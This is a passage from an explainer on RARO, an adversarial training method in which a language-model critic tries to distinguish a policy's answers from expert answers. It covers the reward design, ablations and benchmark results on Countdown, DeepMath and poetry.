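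and the sum covers every chain of reasoning that might lead to the answer, which is far too many to compute. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by letting the model reason however it likes and rewarding only correct answers, but this requires a program that can check them.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the checker with an adversarial method called RARO. The policy reasons and then answers. A critic sees this answer and the expert's, but not the reasoning, and isn't told which is which. The critic reasons in writing, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly.

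Without the option to declare a tie, the critic would have to guess when both answers are equally good, which would add random noise to the policy's reward. This problem gets worse as the policy improves. In one setting, the critic received a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, so a critic trained to maximize its reward will declare a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of choosing correctly.

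A single language model serves as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of the policy's earlier answers. Without them, the policy cycled through a few ways of exploiting the critic's errors, reusing each one after the critic could no longer detect it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a related method to stabilize GAD's discriminator.

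Cai and colleagues tested RARO on small models with three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. In the third task, the model wrote poems, and GPT-5 judged whether each was better than an expert's poem on the same prompt:

| Task and model size | Before training | Cloning | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
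| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO beat cloning on every task, along with three other methods that need no checker. The strongest of these three on DeepMath rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, and it reached 49.3% with the larger model. On Countdown, RARO came close to reinforcement learning with a checker, and the model learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high. On DeepMath, RARO trailed reinforcement learning with a checker by nine or ten points. The critic's task is harder there because telling a right answer from a wrong one may require solving the problem.

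RARO's accuracy depends on several of its components. On DeepMath with the smaller model, accuracy fell to about the level of cloning when the critic answered without reasoning or when the researchers removed the store of old answers. It was 38.6% without the option of a tie. RARO also needs more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, because the critic has to learn its task first. In the poetry task, the rewards of the policy and the critic swung back and forth during training. The only evidence that the poems improved is another language model's judgment.

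RARO's critic is still useful after training, whereas GAIL's discriminator ideally ends up unable to tell the learner from the expert. The policy can generate 16 answers to a problem, and the critic can compare them in pairs in a knockout tournament. On DeepMath, this raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.
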